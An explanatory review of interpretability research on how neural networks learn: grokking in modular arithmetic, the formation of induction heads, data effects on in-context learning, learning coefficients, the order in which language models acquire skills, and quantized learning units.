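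As a network grokked, its updates became more concentrated. One measure of this concentration changed by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 runs that grokked, and by a comparable amount in only one of the 24 that did not. However, 18 of those 24 had no weight decay. The other six are a fairer comparison because they had the same weight decay as the runs that grokked, though they never learned their task. The one run with a comparable change was among these six.

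The leading directions did not correspond to any of the usual components and were spread almost evenly over the attention heads. Moving the weights along one leading direction changed the activations in about 40 independent directions out of 128. Xu also trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that tries to split activations into separate features, but the features affected by the leading directions overlapped no more than the features affected by random directions.

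Xu then asked which questions a movement would affect. Let h(a, b; θ) be the network's activations for the pair a and b with weights θ. For a small movement ε along direction v, the size of the effect is

f(a, b) = ‖h(a, b; θ + εv) − h(a, b; θ)‖²

This is a function f over the inputs, whatever neurons or heads produce it. For addition, Xu averaged f over all pairs with the same sum and measured how much of its variation came from a single frequency. For the three leading directions, the shares were 33%, 16% and 40%, always at frequency 25 or 26, compared with about 2% for an even spread. The next two directions, which lie below the edge, still reached 18% and 12%, so the leading directions differ less clearly from the others than the comparison with an even spread suggests.

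For multiplication, Xu found little structure until changing the coordinates by replacing each number with its discrete logarithm, the power to which one must raise a fixed number to get it. Modulo 97, for example, 25 is 5² and 28 is 5³, so their product is 5⁵, or 21. Multiplying the numbers means adding the powers, and with the powers as coordinates, the share of the strongest direction at one frequency rose from about 5% to 32%. For subtraction, the leading directions were no more concentrated than the others. For a² + b², none of the five sets of coordinates Xu tried gave a dominant frequency, and combining features from addition and multiplication accounted for only 16% of the variation in the activations.

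Xu trained one network on addition, multiplication and a² + b² together. Frequency 26, which the network used for addition, had a 20% share in the a² + b² task, compared with 9% in a network trained on a² + b² alone. This suggests that the tasks shared something, but it does not show that the network needed that frequency to learn a² + b². Blocking movement along the leading directions, as Honarvar did with modes, would be a stronger test.

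Xu concludes that the structure of learning lies in functions over inputs and that tools for studying components cannot detect it. The results for addition support a more limited claim, because Nanda and colleagues had already found the circles in a network's embedding and neurons. Researchers can therefore find them in components once they know what to look for. Xu found a related pattern in the updates, but this also required the right coordinates. The main published spectra come from one seed, at checkpoints after grokking, so they are weak evidence about how the pattern develops.

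### Knowing the candidates in advance

Modular addition makes the unit easy to find because it has a simple symmetry. Adding 1 to the input *a* moves the correct answer one place around a clock face. Waves suit this task because a shifted wave is still a wave of the same frequency. A researcher can therefore list all the frequencies before training and measure each one at every checkpoint. Ding and colleagues could change one frequency without changing the others only because they already knew how to separate them.

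This knowledge does not make the results trivial, because the mathematics does not require a network to use waves, or determine how many it will use or which ones will survive a particular run. Networks can also fit the data by memorising the training questions, and they often do that first. But knowing which features to look for removes what is usually the hardest part of the problem. Nanda and colleagues still needed a great deal of manual analysis, and their measures apply only to this task. There is no comparable list of possible features for language. Even in modular arithmetic, Xu found no simple set of coordinates after replacing a + b with a² + b².

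## How attention heads that copy earlier patterns form

One circuit in language models copies patterns from earlier in the text. Researchers can recognise it well enough to look for it from the first checkpoint, and it usually forms within a short period early in training. Researchers have tried to explain its formation by its component parts, the training data and the geometry of the loss.

### Completing a repeated pattern

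An attention head calculates a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, gives the closest matches the most weight, and outputs the weighted average of those tokens' values.

If a story mentions "Mira Voss" and later "Mira" again, with each name a single token, two attention heads can together predict "Voss". The first, a previous-token head, records at each position which token came before it, so the position of "Voss" holds a record of "Mira". At the second "Mira", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, has a query that matches this record. It gives most of its attention to the position of "Voss" and raises the probability that "Voss" comes next. Its rule, [A][B] … [A] → [B], works for any two tokens, even a pair that never appeared together in the training data.

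Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use what came earlier in a text, as the gap between a model's average loss on the 50th token and its average loss on the 500th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and it then stayed near 0.4 in models of very different sizes. A gap of 0.4 means that the right token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a small bump. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-step circuit, showed none of these changes.

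With this change, the models became better at finishing "Dursleys" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* once the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other kinds of in-context learning together. They therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

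k′_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1)

Here j is the position, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. This change does part of what a previous-token head does, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with it developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, this experiment intervenes on the circuit's formation, whereas removing induction heads from a finished model does not. In small attention-only models, removing them eliminated almost all in-context learning. But the mixed keys also make the previous token available to every other mechanism, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate induction. Olsson and colleagues considered their evidence on large models mostly correlational.

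### Three parts that have to work together

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on a simpler task to find out why the change is so abrupt. Each sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network could find the answer only in the sequence itself. It soon learned to choose one of the two labels shown, which gave 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

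An induction circuit has to carry information forward from the previous token, match the query to the right key, and copy the label to the output. Singh and colleagues isolated these parts by clamping, or fixing chosen activations at the values a working circuit would produce while training the rest of the network. They clamped the activations from the first training step so they could see how the remaining parts developed when the others already worked.

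| Parts supplied from the start | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token, without copying its content | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Abruptly, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a change over about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and copying | Almost smoothly |
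| The previous-token step and matching | Smoothly |

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, and let the loss be ½(1 − abc)². The gradient for a then contains the product bc:

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

If all three start at 0.1, each grows at first at a rate of only about 0.01. The product abc takes 8.1 units of time to reach 0.125, but only 1.4 more to reach 0.73. If b and c equal 1 from the start, then da/dt = 1 − a, and the plateau disappears. Each part improves slowly while the others are weak, so three gradual processes can produce a sudden change.

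The parts also explain how the data affect the delay. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of characters, matching took longer to learn but copying did not. Increasing the number of labels slowed only copying. Both changes postponed the jump in the complete network, so measuring only the finished induction head would have shown two similar delays without revealing their different causes.

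The choice of head is less predictable. Layer 2 had eight heads, and the network could reach about 98% accuracy with only the strongest, head 3, left on. It also reached about 98% with head 3 removed, because the weaker heads together compensated for the loss. A researcher who only removed heads one at a time would have concluded that none mattered much.

Singh and colleagues also retrained the network from the same initial weights, each time with only one layer 2 head active. This is close to the test that lottery ticket research lacks, because they chose the sub-network before training. Every head could learn the task alone, though more slowly than the full network, so no single head was necessary. Head 3 learned fastest alone and became the strongest in the full network, as one would expect if the heads were racing to learn the task. But head 1, the second to emerge in the full network,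 was among the slowest alone, so head 3 may have helped it develop.

### Two strategies that share a layer

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, the same group (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) then studied a task on which in-context learning appears and later fades. They gave each of 12,800 characters a permanent label and 20 different drawings. Each sequence still included a labelled drawing of the character the network had to label, so the network could either read the label from the sequence or remember it from training.

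To see which it did, the researchers swapped the two labels in a sequence. Early in training, the network followed the swapped labels, so it was using the context. Later, it gave the label it had learned for that character, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence. This second strategy combines memory and context, because the network uses the label it learned to find the matching label in the sequence, then copies it.

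The two strategies use the same second layer. When Singh and colleagues put the final layer 2 weights into earlier checkpoints, each checkpoint behaved almost as it had with its own weights, except at the very start of training. The change of strategy came from layer 1, where heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The induction heads in layer 2 remained but became part of a different computation. Someone who tracked only those heads might have wrongly concluded that in-context learning had also survived.

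Sharing a layer also helps in-context learning appear. When labels changed at random between sequences, so that memorising them was useless, the network had great difficulty learning the task from scratch. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it a fixed second layer from a finished run that had ended with the memory-based strategy. It could even use a second layer from a run in which in-context learning had never been possible, but only if they took that layer after about 10 to 32 million training sequences.

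The strategies also compete, because a layer 1 head cannot fully attend to two positions at once. Once the memory-based strategy had fully formed, in-context learning did not emerge, even on data that normally produce it. This is more direct evidence of competition than researchers have for the circuits in grokking. But it also means that whether a strategy develops depends on more than its own strength and the remaining error. The other strategy must be developed enough to provide a useful second layer, but not so much that it has taken over the first.

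Singh and colleagues put these relations into a small model. Simplified to single numbers, its loss is

L = [(1 − abc)² + μ](1 − dbc)² + κa²d²

Both strategies use b and c, but the first also uses a and the second uses d. The constant κ penalises having a and d together. If μ is positive, only the second strategy can bring the loss to zero, so a grows first and later shrinks if it learns faster than d. If μ is zero, both strategies can reach zero loss and the faster one should last. The researchers therefore looked for data on which reading the context would work as well as remembering. They put the same drawing in both the context and the question, which makes matching easier. In-context learning then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer.

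### Data that produce in-context learning

Whether in-context learning appears depends on some properties of the data. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) reports that transformers develop it when the data are bursty, meaning the same items recur close together, and contain many rare classes. An unusual surname, for example, may appear ten times on one page and never again. In-context learning is also stronger when an item's meaning changes between contexts. Each of these three properties makes memorised answers less useful or the recent context more informative.

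How often each class appears in the training data also matters. If the r-th most common class occurs in proportion to 1/r, the hundredth appears a hundredth as often as the first. With data skewed this way, a single transformer could both memorise and learn from context. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, did not develop in-context learning even on naturalistic data, so the outcome depends on the architecture as well as the data.

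These experiments changed the whole training distribution. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for individual samples in ordinary text that build induction heads. They scored each sample by estimating how much a particular head's tendency to complete repeated patterns would change if the sample were given more weight. The score resembles the dot products used to divide a gradient step among examples, but it uses only the head's own parameters and corrects for curvature.

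The researchers then retrained Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Ignoring the gradients of the highest-scoring samples (at most 10% of the total) delayed or suppressed induction heads, while repeating these samples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. Many of the most influential samples were LaTeX, XML or apparently meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". In-context learning rose and fell with the heads. This supports a causal link between the two, although repetitive text might also improve in-context learning in another way.

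The heads eventually reached similar strengths with or without the extra samples. Induction heads also kept developing when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples during the critical period. The influential samples therefore change how fast the heads form, but no small set of them is necessary. Samples that Chen and colleagues had selected for one induction head also affected the others, which suggests that the data promote induction in general without determining which head performs it.

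They also asked a language model to describe the patterns in the influential samples and write programs that generated similar text. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10% to 16% across four model sizes. Patterns found with the 14-million-parameter model raised the 160-million-parameter model's score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for patterns found with the larger model itself. Researchers could therefore identify useful data on a small model before training a larger one.

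### When an example matters

The effect of an example also depends on what the network already knows. Lee and colleagues measured this by making many small random changes to the weights around a checkpoint. If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together, extra weight on one should lower the loss on the other. In symbols, the influence of example i on example j is

I_ij = −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j)

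where ℓ_i and ℓ_j are the two losses. A negative value means that example i helps the network learn example j.

The first test of this used a linear network that learned the properties of living things, like the one that distinguishes animals from plants before it separates the canary from the salmon. The example "dog" helped the network learn about the sparrow while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but hindered it later, when it was separating mammals from birds. Removing "dog" for 100 passes through the data had the greatest effect when the measured influence of "dog" was strongest. This influence peaked earlier for the sparrow than for the cat, which shares a more specific category with the dog.

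In one experiment on induction heads, the attention heads that copy earlier patterns, a transformer with 3 million parameters was trained with the weight of repeated patterns quadrupled for 500 steps at a time. Without this change, the heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight during the first 500 steps, or from step 1,000, delayed the heads or kept them from forming properly. Extra weight from step 2,000 hardly changed when they formed, while in later periods it sped up formation, in some runs to about step 5,000. The influence measured in the unmodified run indicated which periods would help. All the runs shared the same initial weights and data order, so the timing of the extra weight must explain the differences, but the experiment cannot show how much the favourable period varies between seeds.

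Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples in one period of training with others from earlier or later in the dataset, and these worked about as well. Lee and colleagues instead presented the same kind of sample in different periods. The two results are compatible, though they may seem to conflict, if useful samples are spread evenly through the dataset while the network's ability to learn from them changes.

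A second apparent conflict is with Wang and Murfet, who increased the weight of repeated patterns from the first step and found that induction heads formed sooner. They kept the extra weight throughout training, so its benefit in the favourable period probably outweighed any early harm. Their small models also formed more induction heads, often three when repeated patterns had four times their usual weight, compared with the normal one or sometimes two.

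### How much room a head has to vary

Lee and colleagues' influence measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, describes how much freedom the parameters have near a solution. Around the solution is a region of parameter space where the loss is within ε of its value at the solution. As ε becomes very small, halving it divides the volume of this region by 2^λ.

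If the loss is w², for example, the values of w that keep the loss below ε cover a range of 2√ε. Halving ε divides the range by √2, so λ is ½. For a loss of w⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ is ¼. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. One can read λ as the number of bits of extra precision needed to halve the remaining error, so a lower value means a simpler solution.

Rescaling the weights without changing the function can change sharpness but not λ. In the network with two weights and loss ½(ab − 1)², λ is ½ at every solution because each has one curved direction and one flat one.

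Researchers can only estimate λ for a transformer, which they do by sampling nearby weights and measuring the average rise in loss. The method assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum, which is seldom true during training. Wang and colleagues, who followed the sixteen heads of a two-layer model, therefore trusted the order of their estimates more than the exact values. They estimated λ for each head by varying its weights and holding all the others fixed.

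In the second layer, the induction heads and the bracket-matching head ended with low values of λ. Heads that had memorised many common sequences ended with higher values, as expected if λ measures the complexity of what a head has learned. The two induction heads had almost equal values on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code. When Wang and colleagues removed that head, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

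The estimates on code also showed that the two heads formed several thousand steps apart. To check this, the researchers removed each head in turn at successive checkpoints and measured the in-context learning that remained. With one head removed, in-context learning improved at about the time the other head's estimate peaked. Two transitions can therefore look like one in the whole model.

In principle, the theory also predicts when a network should change solutions. An ideal Bayesian learner that has seen n examples prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

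nL + λ ln n

where L is the average loss per example. Suppose a new solution lowers the loss by 0.001 but has a λ that is higher by 10. The learner will prefer it only after about 117,000 examples, when the saving of 0.001n exceeds the extra cost of 10 ln n. But gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, and Wang and Murfet describe the correspondence between the two as a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues used λ to follow heads as they formed, not to forecast when they would.

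Wang and Murfet used a related measurement in parameter space to find data that would speed up the formation of the induction circuit. They calculated how extra weight on each token would affect each head's room to vary, then looked for the main patterns in the results. One pattern linked the circuit to repeated text, and they used it to choose which tokens to reweight. Retraining confirmed that the circuit then formed faster.

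### Timing, location and persistence

| Account | When induction heads form | Which head takes the role | Whether the ability appears or fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | When three parts fit together (tested by supplying parts) | The head that learns fastest alone should lead (true of the strongest head, not of the rest) | It fades when layer 1 changes its role (tested by exchanging layers between checkpoints) |
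| Data | Earlier with more repetition at the right stage (tested by reweighting and repetition) | No prediction, though more repetition can produce more heads | It depends on burstiness, rare classes and changing meanings (tested by changing the data) |
| Local learning coefficient | Estimates change as heads form (correlation) | Estimates distinguish heads as they specialise (correlation) | Among equally accurate solutions, the simpler should win (tested on parentheses, not induction heads) |

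The data and circuit accounts both predict when the heads form, and they are compatible. More labels make copying harder to learn, and the circuit account shows that this delays the heads. The data account is easier to apply to ordinary language models because clamping requires researchers to know what each part of the network should compute. The most detailed results so far come from small networks trained on artificial tasks.

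None of the accounts reliably predicts which heads will become induction heads, and the heads in that role can change during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) scores every head separately at each checkpoint, which captures some early induction heads that would be missed by tracing only the final ones backwards. In OLMoE, a language model in the billion-parameter class, the two strongest heads at formation had induction scores 165 and 156 times what evenly spread attention would give. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 3 and 1. In a Pythia model, one of the two leading heads fell from 164 to about 50, the minimum the study required for an induction head.

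Researchers can influence where induction heads form by changing how they build the model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studies 3-billion-parameter models, some of which grow deeper during training by copying layers. Adding layers early in training disrupted the matching of repeated patterns, but it soon recovered. Most of the strongest induction heads in the finished models came from copies of early ones that had continued to train. A head's position in such a model depends partly on which layers the designers copied, which can't be determined from the training text or the head's learning speed.

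## The order in which language models learn

Induction heads form at a fairly predictable stage of training. If a language model's other abilities also appear in a predictable order, the data could be the reason, because all such models learn from text in which some patterns are more common and simpler than others. Measurements of the training set might then be enough to predict when a model learns each ability, without reference to circuits or features.

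### Averages before details

The simplest statistics of a set of images are the mean, which gives the average value of each pixel, and the covariance, which measures how each pair of pixels varies together. Higher-order statistics describe patterns among three or more pixels. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) derived the order in which a single neuron learns to use these statistics. The neuron separates two classes using a weighted sum of its inputs. Its weights first turn towards m, the difference between the class means, and then towards Σ⁻¹m, where Σ is the covariance within the classes. Higher-order statistics affect the weights only later.

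Suppose the class means differ by 2 on each of two independent inputs, whose variances within a class are 1 and 4. The neuron starts by weighting both inputs equally, then reduces the weight on the noisier input to a quarter of the weight on the other. If the inputs are normally distributed within each class, this raises its accuracy from about 81% to 87%. The boundary between the classes stays a straight line throughout, so the neuron uses more complex statistics without computing a more complex kind of function.

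Nobody can solve the equations for a deep network in this way, so Refinetti and colleagues trained a ResNet18 separately on CIFAR-10 photographs and on three imitations of them, starting from the same weights each time. They then tested every trained network on real photographs.

| Training images | Statistics shared with the photographs | Steps for which accuracy matched the original run |
|---|---|---|
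| Random images drawn from bell curves | Mean and covariance of each class | About 50 |
| Images from a generative adversarial network | Some higher-order statistics too | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | More of the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 |

The means and covariances were enough to reproduce the network's progress for the first 50 steps. Other architectures, including a vision transformer, learned in the same order. A ResNet18 pretrained to classify ImageNet did too, and its initial weights were large and strongly correlated. The order is therefore unlikely to come only from starting with random weights.

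Two networks can be equally accurate and still use different information. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks on real images and tested them on artificial ones. Some of the test images were random except that they had the right statistics for their class. Accuracy peaked first on images with only the right pixel values, and peaked later and higher on images that also had the right covariances. Early in training, some networks classified the random pixels more accurately than real photographs.

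Belrose and colleagues made other test images by altering photographs from one class to match the mean and covariance of another, changing the pixels as little as possible. After about 1,000 steps, one network assigned more than 40% of these images to the new class, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. By the end of training, the figure had often fallen below 10%. This is stronger evidence than matching accuracy curves, because changing these statistics changed the network's answers at the stage when it was predicted to rely on them.

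### Counting words and pairs

The simplest statistics of text are the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. A sequence of n tokens is called an n-gram. Belrose and colleagues generated two kinds of text, one by drawing each token independently at its usual frequency and the other by choosing each token according to how often it follows the previous one. They then measured the loss of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on both kinds.

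The loss on each kind of text, which reproduced only the frequencies of tokens or token pairs, reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. It presumably rose because the models had begun to predict the richer patterns of real writing. The later fall seems to come from in-context learning, because late in training the largest model's loss was lower towards the end of a passage than near its start.

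This is the basis for describing language models early in training as counters of word pairs. A low loss on such text shows that a model has learned the pair frequencies, but the model may also use other information when it reads real sentences. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested more than 1,400 checkpoints on natural sentences, using transformers and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. The probabilities that the models gave to words correlated most strongly with single-word frequencies at first, then with the frequencies of pairs as training went on, then with those of three-word sequences, and so on.

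Michaelov and colleagues also predicted each model's probabilities from three quantities: a word's frequency, its probability given the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. These explained the most variation early in training, between 86% and 98% depending on the model. The fit then declined, most of all in the largest Pythia models, though the three quantities always explained at least about half of the variation. By then, the largest models were pulling ahead of the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. The counting description thus explains less of a model's behavior as the model becomes more capable.

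Every model went through these phases in the same order, but at different points in training. Models trained on the OpenWebText dataset generally reached each phase in fewer steps than the Pythia models, although each of their steps covered only about a quarter as much text. Larger Pythia models reached the phases earlier than smaller ones, but of two sizes of GPT-2, the larger reached them later. The amount of training text therefore doesn't determine the timing by itself, and we can't tell from these comparisons what else does, because they vary several things at once.

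In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) tracked the loss on a million tokens through five training runs. The models learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones, and their losses on frequent tokens varied less from run to run.

### An implicit curriculum

Word counts cannot easily describe abilities such as translating a word or solving a two-step sum. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 small tasks to find out whether such abilities also appear in a regular order. Fifty-three were simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a letter in capitals. The other 38 combined simple ones, as in turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded the first checkpoint at which each model's accuracy on each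 task passed 80%.

The models learned the tasks in similar orders. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying and working out whom a pronoun refers to came early, followed by changing case, then grammatical endings, then translation, and finally harder and combined tasks. Two models with very different training data, one mostly natural language and the other oriented towards code, had a correlation of 0.87.

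The size of the correlation depends on how one defines learning. When Liu and colleagues instead defined it as reaching a given fraction of a model's own best accuracy on a task, the average correlation fell to between 0.50 and 0.53. They argue, with some justification, that this definition is misleading for weak models, since a model whose accuracy on a task peaks at 10% would pass an 80% relative threshold at 8%. But under the fixed threshold, all the tasks a model never learned tied for last place in its ranking, so two models' rankings could agree closely just because both models failed to learn the same tasks.

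In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task appeared no earlier than its parts. It appeared before one of the parts in 19 cases and before both in three. The 54 cases are weaker evidence for a curriculum than they may seem, because a model that cannot form "running" or use capitals will rarely produce "RUNNING", however it learns. The exceptions are harder to explain. The three clearest all involved giving the first letter of something. The simple version of this task may have been harder than the combined versions, because its example is a whole sentence and theirs are single words.

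Liu and colleagues also looked for the order inside the models. They represented each task by a function vector, an average of the model's activations when it performs the task correctly. Tasks with similar vectors had similar learning curves. The researchers could predict a combined task's curve from the curves of the other tasks, with an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. Using only the simple tasks raised the average error in predicted accuracy by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1.

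A feature-level description can therefore contain information about the order of learning. But the vector comes from prompts the model already answers correctly, so the method reconstructs how an ability developed and cannot forecast one the model lacks. Similar tasks may also end at similar accuracies, so it would be useful to compare the method's predictions with predictions from final accuracy alone.

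### What stays the same across seeds

Liu and colleagues compared models that differ in size, data and design. The effect of chance alone is easier to see in *PolyPythias*, for which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. The seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the data.

Training followed much the same broad course in almost every run. Models began to answer better than chance at about step 1,000, and most of the information about grammar and meaning that could be read from their activations had developed by step 10,000. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were clear exceptions, and both had sudden spikes in their loss. Belrose and colleagues likewise found that the seed hardly changed how the loss on generated text rose and fell.

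Individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. If there are four options and models choose each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Agreement may have peaked early because the models all relied on similar simple statistics, then fallen as they learned things that depended more on the seed. The order in which models learn broad abilities is therefore a better target for prediction than their answers to individual questions.

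### Quanta

To predict the order of learning from frequency, researchers must decide what to count. Tokens and short sequences are easy to count but leave out most of what a capable model does. Tasks such as those of Liu and colleagues reflect their writers' choices. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a unit called the quantum, an indivisible computation such as retrieving a fact or doing a step of arithmetic.

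Their model assumes that a network has either learned a quantum or not, that it learns the most useful quanta first, and that the share of examples needing the k-th most useful quantum is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), for some positive constant α. Under these assumptions, once a network has learned the first n quanta, the loss it could still remove is proportional to n^(−α). Many sudden gains can therefore add up to a smooth scaling law, as in the two-layer network that Ren and colleagues analysed. If the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the network learns the n-th after a time proportional to n^(α+1). With α = 1, a network would need four times as many steps to learn twice as many quanta, which would halve the loss it could still remove.

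Frequency alone cannot be the whole explanation, since some computations are harder to learn than others and some depend on earlier ones. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, added difficulty to the model. Let p be the share of examples that need a missing quantum, which they call its demand. Let s be the average downhill slope of the loss on those examples along the direction in parameter space that would build the quantum, and d the distance the parameters have to move. If the other examples have no systematic effect along this direction, each gradient step covers a distance of about ηps, where η is the learning rate. The time needed to acquire the quantum is therefore about

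T ≈ d/(ηps)

Minniti and colleagues call d/s the conditional complexity. In their terms, acquisition time is proportional to conditional complexity divided by demand. The complexity is conditional because it depends on what the network has already learned. For example, a network may learn to compute x⁸ much more easily once it can square a number, because squaring three times gives x⁸.

Suppose 10% of examples need quantum A, which has a complexity of 2, and 4% need quantum B, which has a complexity of 1.2. Dividing complexity by frequency gives learning times of 20 for A and 30 for B, in suitable units, so the network learns A first. If having A halves the complexity of B, a network that already has A would take only 15 units to learn B from scratch.

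Researchers could easily define complexity, like fitness in the Price equation, in a way that makes the rule true by definition. If they inferred a quantum's complexity from how long a network took to learn it, the rule would fit every run. The rule is testable only if they measure complexity in another way or hold it constant.

### Changing how often a network sees a task

Minniti and colleagues held complexity roughly constant by training a small network on 64 tasks of the same form. In each task, the network had to determine whether exactly one of two particular bits was on, as in XOR. It received a string of 64 random bits and a label identifying the task, but had to learn which two bits mattered. The r-th most common task appeared with frequency proportional to 1/r.

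The network tended to learn common tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. Two new seeds gave −0.77 and −0.71. When Minniti and colleagues reassigned the frequencies so that different tasks were common, the correlations were −0.71 and −0.63. This is the most useful control because it shows that the common tasks weren't just easier for some other reason. Even a correlation of −0.80 leaves considerable variation, which they attribute to differences in how hard tasks are to optimise and to features that several tasks share.

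The researchers also built a hierarchy of 60 tasks, in which the answer to each child task depended on the answer to its parent and on two further bits. A task's learning time was proportional to its frequency raised to the power −0.98, close to the predicted −1, and frequency alone accounted for 91.4% of the variation. Adding a task's depth in the hierarchy as a measure of complexity raised this only to 93.2%, and each level slowed learning by a factor of about 1.14. Frequency predicted learning time this well only because the researchers had defined the tasks and knew which frequencies to count.

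The clearest result comes from a two-level hierarchy. Minniti and colleagues kept every task the same and changed only how often they presented the child tasks relative to the parent tasks. Across three seeds, there were 96 parent-child pairs.

| Frequency of the child relative to its parent | Pairs in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
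| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

One can write the child's answer as a function of the parent's, but the network did not need to master the parent first. When the child was common enough, the network usually found a more direct solution. The way a task can be divided into simpler ones therefore doesn't determine the order in which a network learns them. This also suggests that language models may follow the implicit curriculum, learning simple tasks before combined ones, partly because simple tasks occur more often in ordinary text. Researchers could test this by adding many examples of one combined task to the training data and checking whether the model learns it before its parts.

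It is harder to establish that a network acquires each computation all at once. In another experiment, the answer to each task combined a part specific to that task with a part shared by eight tasks. The best possible loss on such a task is 0.81 bits for a network that knows neither part, 0.5 for one that knows a single part, and zero for one that knows both. On one task, the loss followed the predicted staircase. The network learned the task-specific part by step 750, stayed near 0.5 bits for thousands of steps, and then improved abruptly. However, it first answered every test case correctly at step 11,400, more than 1,000 steps before it passed the researchers' threshold for knowing the shared part. When a network acquires a quantum therefore depends partly on how researchers measure it.

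The theory's scaling predictions had mixed results. When Minniti and colleagues varied the size of the network, the measured exponents were within 6% of the predicted ones. When they varied the amount of data, the exponents depended heavily on which part of the training run they used. In one case the theory predicted 0.253, but the earlier half of the run gave 0.434 and the later half gave 0.116.

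### Recovering units from a trained network

In the parity experiments, the researchers chose the units in advance. To test whether units could be found in a network without choosing them first, Minniti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on 300 numbers of up to six digits to write them in English, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". At successive checkpoints, they used dot products of gradients to estimate how much the updates to each layer were lowering the loss on each predicted word. They then grouped predictions that improved at the same times, treating membership in a group as all or nothing, and found 13 candidate quanta.

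The candidate quanta, which were restricted to be all-or-nothing, accounted for 45% to 53% of the variation in these estimates, depending on the layer, while the same number of components without that restriction accounted for 75% to 79%. The unrestricted components would be harder to interpret, but the difference means that much of what happened during training did not fit neatly into discrete units.

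Next, the researchers trained a separate model, with a switch for each candidate quantum, to imitate the transformer at 200 of its checkpoints. This recovered model has 35.7% as many parameters as the transformer. Given the correct words so far, it chose the same next word as the transformer in 84.7% of cases. When each had to write whole numbers unaided, the transformer was right 70.3% of the time and the recovered model 45.7%, because one wrong word makes the whole answer wrong. Training an ordinary network the size of the recovered model to imitate the transformer would show how much of the agreement is due to the quanta.

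Many of the recovered model's parts had recognisable functions, such as responding to the last two digits of a group of three. They also appeared in roughly the predicted order. In a finer division into 22 components, those that appeared later tended to have lower demand relative to their complexity, with a rank correlation of about −0.77. The researchers estimated complexity from how many groups of weights the updates involved, so they did not have to infer it from learning time. But all the components came from one training run and were not independent of each other, so this result is little more than a consistency check.

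Some quanta passed messages to others, and deleting these messages lowered the recovered model's accuracy by 8 percentage points. The messages therefore matter in the recovered model, but the transformer it imitates may work differently. Blocking one quantum's updates during training, as Honarvar did with modes, would test this.

### A training aid is not an explanation

The transformer often made mistakes on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002, and the recovered model had no clear unit for handling them. Minniti and colleagues therefore wrote a short program for naming numbers, divided it into 20 steps, and trained a new model with one quantum for each step. This model named 97.8% of the test numbers correctly, compared with 84.2% for a transformer of about the same size.

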